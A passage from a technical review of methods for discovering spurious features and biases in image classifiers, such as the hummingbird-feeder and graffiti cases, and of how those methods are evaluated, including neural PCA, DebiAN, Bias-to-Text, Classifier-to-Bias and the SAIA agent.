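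With an ordinary classifier, this procedure produces meaningless noise, because pixel changes too small for people to see are enough to raise a feature's activation. Both research groups therefore used adversarially robust networks. During training, an algorithm slightly distorts the images in whatever way most increases the network's error, and the network learns to classify the distorted images correctly. Raising a feature's activation then requires a visible change. Attribution maps such as Grad-CAM also work better on robust networks.

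This resistance lowers accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 classifies 57.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly, while a standard ResNet-50 in their comparison classifies 81.2%. Few people would deploy the robust network, so a bias found in it matters only if ordinary classifiers share it. Many do share the biases found by Neuhaus and colleagues, who conclude that the training images are mainly responsible. But searching a robust network can miss some biases of ordinary classifiers. The robust network has learned to disregard faint changes to the pixels, so it is unlikely to reveal a dependence on details such as the traces of JPEG compression that Stojnić and colleagues studied.

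### From 10,000 directions to 322 features

Each class has 2,048 directions, too many for anyone to look at every drawing. Neuhaus and colleagues drew the 128 directions with the largest variance and kept the ten whose drawings the network most confidently assigned to the class. The drawing procedure raises only the part of the logit that comes from one direction, so high confidence suggests that this direction alone may be enough to trigger the class.

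A machine-learning researcher then went through all 1,000 classes and marked a direction as spurious if it met three criteria:

- the drawing mainly showed an object that does not belong to the class;
- the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$ consistently showed this object;
- the Grad-CAM maps were mostly active away from the class object.

The researcher spent about 45 seconds on each class, or less than five seconds per direction, and about 13 hours on the whole of ImageNet. The researcher marked 337 directions as spurious. A second person checked them and removed those the two disagreed on, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

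Some of the 322 features lead classifiers to predict a class that isn't in the picture. Graffiti alone makes them answer "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves or other plants make them answer "koala". In one case, they answered "koala" even though a grasshopper, which has its own ImageNet class, was sitting in the leaves. Other features, such as the water jets of fireboats and fountains, appear in two classes but are more common in one of them. Ordinary testing can reveal this second type, because many fountain pictures include a jet. Errors on graffiti without a freight car will probably go unnoticed until someone uses the classifier.

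A single direction can also cover more than one thing. When Neuhaus and colleagues sorted a large photo collection by the feeder direction, many of the top pictures showed red flowers. Hummingbird feeders often have parts that imitate flowers, and the drawing contained red flowers too. The label "bird feeder" is therefore a person's summary, and the direction is somewhat broader.

### Why a longer list missed the feeder

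In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the earlier study to the remaining 768 classes. They report 630 spurious features in 357 classes, almost twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues found, and 15 classes for which all five features were spurious. However, the 630 do not include the hummingbird feeder, the graffiti or the koala's eucalyptus.

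The larger total comes mostly from a looser standard. Three votes out of five were enough to label a feature spurious, and according to Neuhaus and colleagues, the workers needed the altered images only when the heat maps were inconclusive. The procedure didn't require the feature to trigger the class by itself. Some of the 630 spurious features are helpful. Singla and colleagues point out that the glare of a flame can hide a matchstick, and the flame is then good evidence that a matchstick is there. Other spurious features may not have a stable meaning. When workers compared heat maps from a wider range of images, they agreed that the maps showed the same thing for 96% of core features but only 87% of spurious ones.

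The feeder is missing because the method ranks features by their average contribution, which tends to hide the feeder because it appears in only a minority of the class's training images. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the logit in the 15% of hummingbird photographs that show a feeder and nothing in the others, while another adds 0.5 in every photograph. Their average contributions are 0.3 and 0.5, so the second ranks higher. Their variances are 0.51 and 0, so a method based on variation would find the first.

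The most important features of a class also tend to duplicate each other. Neuhaus and colleagues applied neural PCA to Singla and Feizi's own robust network, so that only the method differed. For "badger", three of the top five features had exactly the same five most activating images. For "groom", four features looked nearly alike, but the workers had voted three of them spurious and one core. The five PCA directions for "groom" included ones for a bride, ceiling lights, and trees or bushes. PCA directions are less likely to repeat one another because they are at right angles, but two pairs of directions for "lumbermill" still showed mostly the same tree trunks and planks.

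This comparison comes from the developers of one of the two methods. They also report that Singla and colleagues found no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, but the developers had picked those classes from their own discoveries. A test set picked from Singla and colleagues' list would probably favour Singla and colleagues' method. Neither list is complete, and nobody knows how many spurious features an ImageNet classifier has.

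### When location is no guide

Both searches depend on a person who can see that a heat map is off the object, which is often impossible to judge for a scene. The same feature can also be core for one class and spurious for another. Singla and colleagues found a feature that apparently responds to mountains, which the workers judged core for "volcano" and "valley" but spurious for "ski" and "marmot". Nearly every feature in a Places365 classifier could likewise be core or spurious depending on the class, because almost anything in the picture could be part of the scene.

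This may be why no study of Places365 has produced a list like these. The nearest equivalent is the experiment in which Bau and colleagues switched off units in a scene classifier. They repeated it for each of the 365 classes, ranking the units on training images and measuring the loss of accuracy on separate ones. The results show which units the classifier relies on to recognize each class, but not whether it should rely on them.

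Some newer methods replace the heat map with a list of words. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automatically compares the features of a ResNet-50 with concepts expected for a class and with spurious ones, and reports the matches for 26 ImageNet classes. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, compared class weights with words and found, for example, that firemen in a picture of a peafowl made a classifier label the picture "fire truck". But a person or a language model still has to decide which words belong to a class. Two methods from 2026 use statistics about the network instead, and would in principle suit scenes as well as objects.

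### Concept circuits

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for concepts that a network relies on to recognise an object but that seldom appear with it. Their method works on vision transformers, in which each layer contains a small network called an MLP. They train a single substitute for all the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a large dictionary of concepts, only a few of which may be active at once. This restriction pushes each concept towards a single recognisable meaning, such as a colour in an early layer, wheels in a middle one or a school bus in a late one.

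Every concept $s$ has a vector $d_s^{\,l}$, which it adds to the computation at layer $l$, and every concept $t$ has a vector $e_t$, the pattern that activates it. The strength of the link from $s$ to a later concept $t$ is

$$w_{s\to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} d_s^{\,l},\; e_t \Big\rangle$$

where the sum runs over the layers between them. These vectors are fixed once training ends, so the link is a property of the network and not of any one photograph. Chen and colleagues call the resulting graph a global concept circuit.

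One way to look for biases in a class is to pick the concept with the most influence on the class's logit and compare two numbers for every concept that feeds into it. The first is the strength of the link, and the second is how often the two concepts are active in the same images of the class, counted over ImageNet and two other photo collections. Concepts that are strongly linked to the chosen concept and often active with it count as causal. Those that are often active with it but weakly linked are probably common to many classes. Those that are strongly linked but rarely active with it are flagged as spurious, which requires no human labeling.

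The rule makes sense for the feeder, which most hummingbird pictures lack. It should work less well for real parts of an object that photographs seldom show, which it would mark as spurious, and for spurious features that are nearly always present, which it would mark as causal. The rest of the keyboard around a space bar is presumably an example of the second error.

Chen and colleagues also found that the link strength $w_{s\to t}$ can be large for two unrelated concepts that rarely occur together, because so many concepts share the same channels. They correct for this by multiplying the link strength by the share of cases in which both concepts are active. To check the correction, they disabled the ten concepts with the strongest links in each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes by setting each concept to its average value. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for three transformers: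 CLIP, DINO (trained on unlabelled photographs) and one trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Concepts disabled | CLIP | DINO | ImageNet-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 76 | 70 |
| Ten at random | 66 | 73 | 66 |
| Ten with the strongest corrected links | 22 | 62 | 44 |
| Ten with the strongest uncorrected links | 48 | 67 | 60 |
| Ten most often active together with the target | 50 | 72 | 62 |

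The corrected links clearly identify concepts that the networks use, but the correction is hard to combine with the search for biases. The rule looks for strong uncorrected links between concepts that rarely occur together, and accidental interference also produces such links. Applying the rule to corrected links creates a different problem, because the correction has already weakened the links of the rare concepts that the rule is meant to find.

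A test on many classes would show how much this matters, but Chen and colleagues report discoveries for only two, in a transformer trained on ImageNet. They found graffiti for "freight car" and the feeder for "hummingbird", both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported. These results show that the rule can recover known biases, but not how many concepts it flags wrongly or whether it finds anything new. Chen and colleagues also describe their work as the first to seek spurious correlations without knowledge of the subject, although Li and Xu's 2021 search didn't need such knowledge either. A person still has to identify each flagged concept by looking at the images that activate it most.

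In a second experiment, a simple classifier on top of CLIP recognised only 48% of the water birds on land in Waterbirds. Chen and colleagues traced which concepts were active in pictures with water backgrounds and in pictures with land backgrounds, assumed that concepts found in only one group represent the background, and disabled them. Accuracy on water birds on land rose to 71%, while accuracy on land birds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen active concepts instead lowered accuracy on water birds on land to 22%. This is good evidence that the concepts are meaningful, but the experiment didn't discover the bias, because the researchers had to know that the background was the problem in order to sort the pictures.

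### Gradient probes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) start from a classifier's mistakes. If a biased classifier calls a water bird a land bird, the cause is probably a lack of water in the picture, since the bird itself is there. If it calls a land bird a water bird, the cause is probably water in the background. In both cases, a small correction to the network's internal state should affect the concept "water" more than the concept "webbed feet".

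The method needs a finished classifier, whose weights it leaves alone, and a set of new pictures with class labels. It does not need labels for backgrounds or any other possible bias. For each class, it cuts patches from the pictures that the classifier assigned to the class and records the feature vector $a$ of each patch. It then looks for about ten concept vectors $q_m$ such that every feature vector is roughly a sum of them:

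$$a \approx \sum_m u_m\,q_m, \qquad u_m \ge 0$$

This is non-negative matrix factorisation. The amounts $u_m$ cannot be negative, so a concept is either absent or present to some degree, and it cannot cancel out another concept.

The probe itself is one step of the kind that training uses, applied to the feature vector of a misclassified picture instead of the weights:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

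Here $L$ is the loss for the correct label and $d$ the step size. The method breaks $a'$ into concepts again and records which have appeared and which have gone. A concept's bias score is the average of two shares. One is the share of missed pictures of the class in which the concept appears after the step, and the other is the share of pictures wrongly assigned to the class in which it disappears. (Changes in the opposite direction count as negative.)

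Suppose a classifier misses 40 water birds and mislabels 20 land birds as water birds. If the step adds the "water" concept to 30 of the 40 and removes it from 14 of the 20, the concept's score is (0.75 + 0.70)/2 = 0.725. A "webbed feet" concept that appears in 4 of the 40 and disappears from 6 of the 20 scores 0.20. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept that scores above 0.55 as a bias.

They tested the method on three image collections, each with a known bias that matched the label in 95% of the training pictures. The bias was the colour of the digit in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the background in Waterbirds. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that the classifier sorts into blond and not blond, the bias was gender. They did not test an ImageNet or a Places365 classifier.

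The method worked well on Waterbirds, where concepts with scores above 0.55 consisted mostly of background. An automatic labelling program described the typical patches with words such as "bamboo" for land birds and "wave" for water birds. The concepts flagged on CelebA were only weakly related to gender. They showed features such as hair, lips and eye make-up, perhaps because a small patch of a portrait can contain long hair or eyeshadow but not gender as a whole. An auditor who saw only these patches would have to work out what they had in common.

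Vitry and colleagues also removed the flagged concepts from the feature vectors and measured accuracy on the group of pictures that the classifier classified least accurately. The table gives averages over ten training runs, in percent.

| Pictures | Classifier unchanged | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
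| Colored MNIST | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |

Removing concepts helped on Waterbirds and CelebA but hurt on the digits. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape were so entangled in the digit classifier that removing one damaged the other. Removing a real bias can therefore also remove information that the classifier needs.

The method also raised false alarms on the digits. When Vitry and colleagues trained classifiers on digits whose colours were unrelated to their labels, it still flagged between one and two concepts per classifier on average. These concepts had almost no correlation with colour, and removing them lowered accuracy. A threshold of 0.7 would have avoided the false alarms, but the researchers used 0.55 throughout. They had chosen that value on Waterbirds and the digits, where they could check the answers.

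A shortage of mistakes would be another problem for ImageNet, since the method needs enough of them to calculate the two shares. The validation set has 50 images per class, so a classifier that is right 90% of the time misses about five. Those images also don't include feeders without hummingbirds, so the only clue would be the few missed hummingbirds that were not at a feeder. Vitry and colleagues recommend deliberately difficult or unusual pictures for classifiers that make few errors, but an auditor looking for an unknown bias would not know which unusual pictures to collect.

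## How can biases be found in real photographs and put into words?

Searches through a generator's latent space or a network's internal features produce images that a person has to interpret, and many are artificial. Other methods compare how well a classifier recognises different pictures of the same class, mostly real photographs. The newer ones also describe in words how the pictures differ.

### Splitting a class into two groups

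Li, Hoogs and Xu call their method DebiAN, short for Debiasing Alternate Networks. The counterfactual test requires pairs of images that differ in a single attribute. DebiAN replaces it with a fairness criterion called equal opportunity, which a classifier meets if it recognises a class equally often in two groups of pictures. A gender classifier that recognised 95% of long-haired women but only 80% of short-haired women would not meet this criterion.

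With labels for hair length, an auditor could compare the two rates directly. DebiAN has no such labels, so it trains a second network, the discoverer, to form the groups. The discoverer receives photographs that all have the same class label and gives each photograph $i$ a number $d_i$ between 0 and 1, the degree to which it belongs to group 1 rather than group 0. If $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, its average confidence in the two groups is

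$$\bar P_1 = \frac{\sum_i d_i\,p_i}{\sum_i d_i} \qquad\qquad \bar P_0 = \frac{\sum_i (1-d_i)\,p_i}{\sum_i (1-d_i)}$$

Training adjusts the discoverer, while the classifier stays fixed, to lower the loss

$$L_{\text{gap}} = -\log\lvert \bar P_1 - \bar P_0\rvert$$

The loss falls as the two averages move apart. On its own, however, it rewards a useless answer. If the discoverer puts every photograph in group 1, the average of the empty group counts as zero, and the gap equals the classifier's average confidence in the whole class. Li, Hoogs and Xu therefore add a penalty against lopsided splits of $n$ photographs:

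$$L_{\text{even}} = -\log\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\left\lvert \sum_i \big(d_i - (1-d_i)\big)\right\rvert\right)$$

The penalty is zero for an even split and grows without limit as one group empties. Suppose a classifier gives "bedroom" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 for four photographs of bedrooms. These are some of the possible splits:

| Group 1 | Group 0 | Averages | Gap | Loss | Penalty | Total |
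|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.85 and 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.65 and 0.55 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| All four | None | 0.60 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 | infinite | infinite |

Without the penalty, the last split would win with a loss of 0.51. With it, the first split wins.

The penalty also makes rare attributes harder to find. When every photograph belongs fully to one group, the total is $-\log(2s \times \text{gap})$, where $s$ is the smaller group's share of the photographs. To reach the same total, an attribute present in 15% of a class, as the feeder is for hummingbirds, therefore needs more than three times the gap of an attribute present in half the class. Li, Hoogs and Xu acknowledge this trade-off.

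The loss does not require the photographs in a group to share anything a person could name. The winning split in the example only separates the photographs on which the classifier is confident from the others. The two difficult bedrooms might both have narrow beds, or one might be blurred and the other mislabelled.

Li, Hoogs and Xu reply that the discoverer has to assign each photograph to a group by its appearance, and that its groups carry over to pictures it has not seen. They tested this on handwritten digits with a coloured background. The colour of the left half matched the digit in 99% of the training pictures, and that of the right half in 95%. Early in training, the discoverer identified whether each half of a new picture had the digit's usual colour with about 60 to 70% accuracy. An earlier method, which picks out easily learned pictures, did this perfectly for the left half but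 no better than chance for the right.

This test shows that the discoverer can find a planted attribute, and even two at once. It does not show that every group has a single theme, because a network that can learn to recognise bedrooms can presumably also learn several unrelated kinds of difficult bedroom.

#### What DebiAN found in scenes

Li, Hoogs and Xu interpreted the groups using heat maps of the regions the discoverer relied on. For a scene classifier trained on Places, they describe the following differences.

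| Class | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | Larger beds | Twin-size (single) beds |
| Restaurant | Indoors | Outdoors |
| Bridge | Seen from a distance, with water or mountains | Seen from the deck |
| Conference room | One table dominates the picture | Many tables, with the chairs in full view |

Two of these resemble Li and Xu's findings with generated images, in which a second bed or a different arrangement of tables lowered the classifier's confidence. Twin-size beds often come in pairs, so the bedroom findings may describe the same dependence. The agreement is useful because the two methods have different weaknesses. Generated images can contain generator errors, and less of the room stays the same from one photograph to the next than in a generated series.

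In the new result, the classifier also could not have been choosing "hotel room" or "dormitory room" instead, because it had only the ten classes that Places shares with LSUN, another scene collection, and LSUN has neither label. But the example pictures were selected, and nobody counted how many photographs in each group fit the description. Li, Hoogs and Xu say that such counts are hard to make because no dataset has labels for attributes that nobody had thought of.

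They could make a closer comparison with portraits, because the collection they used identifies the person in each picture. They looked at how the discoverer divided photographs of the same woman. One group showed more of her hair than the other, and a gender classifier was less confident when less hair was visible. All the women shown had long hair, so a label for hair length would not have revealed the difference. Pose and lighting still varied between the photographs.

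#### Using the groups in training

DebiAN can also alternate between training the classifier and training the discoverer. After the discoverer forms its groups, photographs in the group with lower average confidence count up to twice as much in the classifier's next training step. The discoverer then looks for any remaining gap.

Li, Hoogs and Xu had no labels for biases in scenes, so they tested DebiAN, their method for removing unknown biases, by training on Places and measuring accuracy on LSUN. DebiAN reached 80.0%, compared with 79.3% for ordinary training. Both figures are averages over three runs, which varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so this small improvement is uncertain. Two other methods of the same kind lowered accuracy to 71.1% and 74.1%.

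The gain was much clearer for the known link between blond hair and gender in CelebA's celebrity portraits. An ordinary classifier of hair colour was right for only 37.9% of the group it handled worst, and DebiAN raised this to 52.9%. Without the penalty against lopsided splits, DebiAN reached only 38.5%, so the penalty did more good than harm there.

### Captioning the mistakes

DebiAN leaves a person to work out what the photographs in a group have in common. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, use a captioning program for this. Their method, Bias-to-Text, collects the pictures of a class that the classifier got wrong and generates a one-sentence caption for each. A second program extracts up to 20 keywords or short phrases from the captions. CLIP then measures how well each keyword fits the pictures. It turns texts and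 images into vectors, and the vectors of a matching text and image point in similar directions. The score of a keyword $a$ is

$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the average cosine between the keyword's vector and those of the pictures, $D_{\text{wrong}}$ contains the misclassified pictures of the class, and $D_{\text{correct}}$ the correctly classified ones. (The published scores seem to be multiplied by 100, since some are larger than a difference between two cosines can be.)

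The score filters out words that describe the class in general. Captions of misclassified water birds in the Waterbirds collection often contain both "bird" and "bamboo". "Bird" scores −0.09 because it fits the correctly classified pictures equally well, while "bamboo" scores 2.85. "Bamboo" points to the collection's known background bias and is more specific than the collection's own label for the background, "land".

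Kim and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on pictures that match the keyword. This is weaker support than it looks, because they calculated both numbers from the same CLIP similarities and the same division into right and wrong answers, which made a strong correlation almost inevitable.

A better test of the keywords is to use them to remove a bias. Kim and colleagues used them to sort training pictures into groups, then trained a classifier with a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% to 90.7%, slightly above the 89.9% that the same method reached with human labels. On the celebrity portraits, it rose from 47.7% to 90.4%, so the keywords picked out the right pictures for at least these two biases. When the researchers examined a portrait classifier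 trained to resist the bias, "man" no longer appeared among the keywords for "blond".

#### Flowers, ants and bees

Kim and colleagues then searched ImageNet for new biases, using CLIP itself as the classifier. CLIP labelled each picture by comparing it with the names of the 1,000 classes. It had not been trained on ImageNet's labels, so the findings may not apply to networks that were.

CLIP recognised 30.0% of the pictures labelled "ant", but only 20.9% of those associated with the keyword "flower", which it often labelled "bee". It recognised 70.8% of pictures of horizontal bars (the gymnastic equipment), but only 9.5% of those associated with "playground", which it tended to label "swing". It recognised 69.1% of pictures of stethoscopes, but only 24.4% of those associated with "baby", which it often mislabelled as a baby's dummy.

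These keywords suggest context biases, but the scores for ants also show how the method can mislead. "Bee" scored 0.99 as a keyword for ants, close to the 1.03 for "flower". Either some pictures labelled "ant" show bees, or the captioning program misidentified ants on flowers as bees, just as the classifier did. The second is quite possible, because the default captioning program and the scoring are both built on CLIP. With another captioning program, the classifier, the captions and the scoring would have been less likely to share a mistake. Kim and colleagues tried four other captioning programs on the portraits and on Waterbirds, and these produced the same main keywords.

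Wrong labels can also look like biases. The classifier predicted "bee" for some pictures labelled "fly". The keyword extracted from these pictures was also "bee", and they did show bees. Kim and colleagues present finding such labelling errors as another use of the method. But a reader would have to look at the pictures, not just the keywords, to learn whether the classifier or the label was wrong.

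Researchers tested a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet on household photographs from countries with different incomes. The keywords taken from the photographs' automatic captions included "cave" for wardrobes and "fire" for stoves. The wardrobe pictures showed no caves, but wardrobes in poorer homes often stood in dark rooms, and the captioning program described one such picture, from Tanzania, as "the cave is full of surprises". A person who looked at the pictures that had produced the keyword found that the network fails on wardrobes in dark rooms.

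Captions are even less useful outside everyday photography. The same program described a chest X-ray as a broken nose, so it would not help find the metal token that a pneumonia detector had learned to rely on.

### Starting from a description of the task

DebiAN and Bias-to-Text both need labelled photographs, which someone who downloads a ready-trained network may not have. *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) needs only the classifier and a description of its task and classes. A language model uses the description to propose attributes for each class and possible values for each attribute, such as "day" and "night" for "lighting". It then writes a caption for every combination of class and value. The method retrieves 20 pictures for each caption, either from CC12M, a collection of 12 million web images, or through a Bing search. It uses the captions as labels, so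 it treats a picture retrieved for "a minibus at night" as a picture of a minibus at night.

The classifier labels the retrieved pictures, and the bias score compares its accuracy across values. Let $A_j$ be the share of pictures of the class with value $j$ that it recognises, and $n$ the number of values. The score of value $j$ is

$$\varphi_j = A_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j} A_k$$

If a classifier recognised 90% of minibuses by day, 80% at dusk and 50% at night, the score for night would be its accuracy minus the average of the other two, or 0.50 − 0.85 = −0.35. Guimard and colleagues count a score above 0.05 or below −0.05 as a bias. They found that one ResNet-50 recognised minibuses more easily by day, in upright pictures and without reflections. A vision transformer did better on rectangular birdhouses than on spherical ones.

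#### Results against Bias-to-Text

Guimard and colleagues compared their method with Bias-to-Text on celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes and on ImageNet-X, a version of ImageNet's validation set with labels for 16 factors such as pose and background. They counted a factor as a true bias if it changed the classifier's accuracy on a class by more than five points. A language program then matched each method's proposed biases with the true ones. The table gives the percentage of true biases that each method found with the correct direction, found with the wrong direction (for example, "better at night" instead of "worse at night"), or missed.

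| Test | Method | Correct direction | Wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | Bias-to-Text | 4.5 | 3.1 | 92.3 |
| Portraits | Classifier-to-Bias, Bing | 12.3 | 6.9 | 80.8 |
| Portraits | Classifier-to-Bias, CC12M | 10.8 | 7.8 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet-X, ResNet-50 | Bias-to-Text | 2.4 | 2.2 | 95.4 |
| ImageNet-X, ResNet-50 | Classifier-to-Bias, Bing | 7.8 | 8.5 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet-X, ResNet-50 | Classifier-to-Bias, CC12M | 11.2 | 11.3 | 77.5 |

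Guimard and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms Bias-to-Text, and it does match more of the labelled biases without using any labelled pictures. But on ImageNet-X its direction was right only about half the time, no better than chance. With CC12M, wrong directions slightly outnumbered correct ones for all four classifiers tested. On ImageNet, the method can therefore suggest which attributes to examine, but its scores do not reliably show which value causes trouble.

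Sampling error could account for much of this. If a classifier recognises 80% of the pictures in a class, its accuracy on 20 random ones will typically be off by about nine points, which is more than the five-point threshold. In a sample of 20, a single picture changes the accuracy by five points.

Retrieval adds more error. According to the supplement to *Classifier-to-Bias*, fewer than half of the retrieved pictures showed both the intended class and attribute. A picture that does not show the class lowers the measured accuracy, regardless of attributes such as lighting.

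The program that matched the proposals with the labelled factors may also have contributed. It compared descriptions by meaning, and programs that do this often rate opposites, such as "simple background" and "complex background", as similar.

A second evaluation used a model that answers questions about pictures to check the biases each method proposed on the validation images. The agreement score is 1 if the method and the model find the same bias or both find none, and −1 if they find opposite biases. For the ResNet-50, Classifier-to-Bias scored 0.26 with Bing and 0.20 with CC12M, and Bias-to-Text scored 0.20. When Guimard and colleagues retrieved pictures from ImageNet itself, Classifier-to-Bias scored 0.28, and it scored 0.40 when they searched only among pictures with the correct class label. Better retrieval would help a lot, but using labels gives up the main advantage of Classifier-to-Bias.

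The language model also proposed some poor attributes. For shields, toasters and lighthouses, it proposed "object presence", with the values "present" and "absent", and the classifier naturally did worse when the object was absent. For a classifier of youthful faces, it proposed age. Guimard and colleagues suggest adding a filter for such cases.

### Testing and revising a guess

Classifier-to-Bias tests each proposal once, but SAIA, a language-model agent that Li and colleagues built, revises its guesses. It can draw its first guesses from the 15 ImageNet pictures that the classifier scores highest for a class. For example, if all the high-scoring vases contain flowers, SAIA can remove the flowers from one picture and measure how far the score falls.

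To check a conclusion, SAIA compares the average score of ten generated pictures that have the attribute with that of ten that lack it. If the averages are too close, it begins another round. It stops after at most ten rounds, and most runs needed only two to four.

Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round took 10 to 20 minutes on one graphics card. Examining all 1,000 ImageNet classes would cost at most about $3,000. But at two to four rounds per class, it would take one card roughly 300 to 1,300 hours.

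#### Planted dependencies

Li and colleagues planted biases in 130 recognisers. Each combines an object detector with a second network that checks for a condition, such as a colour, a material, a setting, or the age or sex of the person with the object. When the condition is missing, the recogniser reduces the detector's score by 90% for strong dependence and by 50% for weak dependence. If the condition is a beach setting, a bird that scores 0.80 at the beach would score 0.08 or 0.40 elsewhere.

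Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three simpler approaches, all based on earlier systems:

- a single description of what the highest-scoring pictures have in common, in the style of a system called MILAN;
- an agent that runs experiments but does not check its conclusion, modelled on an earlier agent called MAIA;
- ten such agents working separately, with the best of their ten conclusions chosen at the end.

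To test each conclusion, they again generated ten pictures that should score high if it was right and ten that should score low, and counted how often the recogniser's response matched the prediction. SAIA's conclusions predicted the scores better over successive rounds for both strong and weak dependence, and came close to matching a correct description of the planted bias. They were consistently less predictive for weak dependence, where even a correct description predicts the scores less well. SAIA did better than all three alternatives in both conditions.

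This comparison somewhat favours SAIA, which used almost the same measure to decide when to stop. But the group of ten agents had a similar advantage, since Li and colleagues chose its best conclusion by that measure, and SAIA still did better. Checking and revising a conclusion seems to help more than making several independent attempts. The results for recognisers that required two attributes together also support this, because the single agent that did not check its conclusion never found both attributes, whereas SAIA usually did.

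An image generator can also mislead an agent that relies on its pictures. To test this, Li and colleagues made the generator return unrelated pictures for half of SAIA's requests. In 80% of these trials, SAIA detected the problem and either ignored the pictures or changed its approach. In another test, they made the generator favour men or women when SAIA requested "a person". SAIA still found that a necktie recogniser depended on the wearer being a man, but it needed more rounds when the generator also favoured men.

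#### From generated pictures to photographs

SAIA also examined two widely used networks. It concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. YOLOv8, a network that detects objects in street scenes, appeared to rely on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues then selected real photographs with and without each attribute.

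| Concept | Generated pictures, with and without | Photographs, with and without |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| Wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.20 |
| Biker (YOLOv8) | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |

Every difference has the same direction in photographs as in generated pictures, but not the same size. CLIP's dependence is smaller in all three cases and almost disappears for wine glasses, while YOLOv8's is much larger. Photographs without crosswalks may also show smaller or more distant pedestrians, so the large gap there may not be due to the crosswalk alone.

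### Biases that are missing from the pictures or hard to describe

All four methods need only the classifier's outputs, whereas Li and Xu's search through a generator's latent space needs the classifier's weights. The four methods differ in what else an auditor has to supply and in what they produce.

| Method | The auditor supplies | Pictures used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebiAN | Photographs with class labels | The same photographs | Two groups and heat maps |
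| Bias-to-Text | Photographs with class labels | The same photographs | Keywords with scores |
| Classifier-to-Bias | A description of the task | Pictures from the web | Named attributes with scores |
| SAIA | The class to examine | High-scoring photographs, generated and edited pictures | A sentence |

DebiAN and Bias-to-Text cannot find a bias if the attribute never varies within the class. Li, Hoogs and Xu point out that if every woman in a dataset has long hair, the discoverer has no short-haired women to put in the other group. Classifier-to-Bias and SAIA can search beyond the dataset, but only for attributes the language model proposes. Guimard and colleagues therefore regard proposing biases and mining them from errors as complementary.

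The hummingbird feeder is an intermediate case, because only some hummingbird photographs include one. DebiAN could separate these from the rest, provided the classifier is much more confident when a feeder is present. Bias-to-Text would probably miss the feeder bias, because the misclassified hummingbirds would mostly be those without a feeder, and captions rarely mention what a picture lacks. A language model might well suggest feeders, since its training text mentions them.

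Even then, the result would show only that hummingbirds are easier to recognise at a feeder. It would not show that an empty feeder is enough to produce the answer "hummingbird", because all four methods are designed to compare pictures that contain the class. The closest any of them comes to testing for such harmful features is the "object absent" proposal, which Guimard and colleagues treat as a mistake. But if a classifier still answered "lighthouse" for many coastal pictures without a lighthouse, that proposal would have revealed a harmful bias.

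Captions can miss biases that are hard to put into words. For example, a caption of a conference room is unlikely to mention that the tables leave the chairs in full view, although a person comparing DebiAN's groups could see it. Of the four methods, only DebiAN has been applied to a network trained on Places, where much of the evidence for a scene's category is in its layout.

DebiAN's discoverer might correctly group pictures by compression traces like those in Stojnić and colleagues' experiments, without anyone being able to tell what distinguished the groups. A language model can name "image compression" as a possible attribute, but searching captions is a poor way to find pictures with particular compression settings. An agent could save the same picture at several settings and compare the scores. SAIA writes its own programs, but its instructions limit it to the tools supplied, which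 generate, edit and describe pictures.

SAIA's tests do not measure this weakness, because Li and colleagues defined most of the planted conditions by giving a network a short text such as "a red bus", so those biases were already easy to put into words. Stronger language models should improve the proposals, since Classifier-to-Bias and SAIA both used models from 2024. Stronger models will help less with an attribute that has no common name, or one that the available pictures cannot show.

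## How can one confirm that a discovered bias is real, and do newer models still have it?

A search for biases produces candidates, such as directions in a latent space, groups of photographs or keywords, and many plausible candidates turn out to be wrong. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* started with 11,225 wrong answers to questions about pictures, all given by GPT-4o, a model that handles text and images. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious correlation, and human annotators agreed in 194 cases. For each suspected feature, the researchers then generated ten pictures with it and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a feature only if it lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in one of three models, which left 124.

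Some of the 124 may still be due to chance. A model that is right 80% of the time on both sets would show a drop of at least three pictures in ten about 8% of the time, and each suspected bias had three chances to pass, one per model.

### What can go wrong with a candidate

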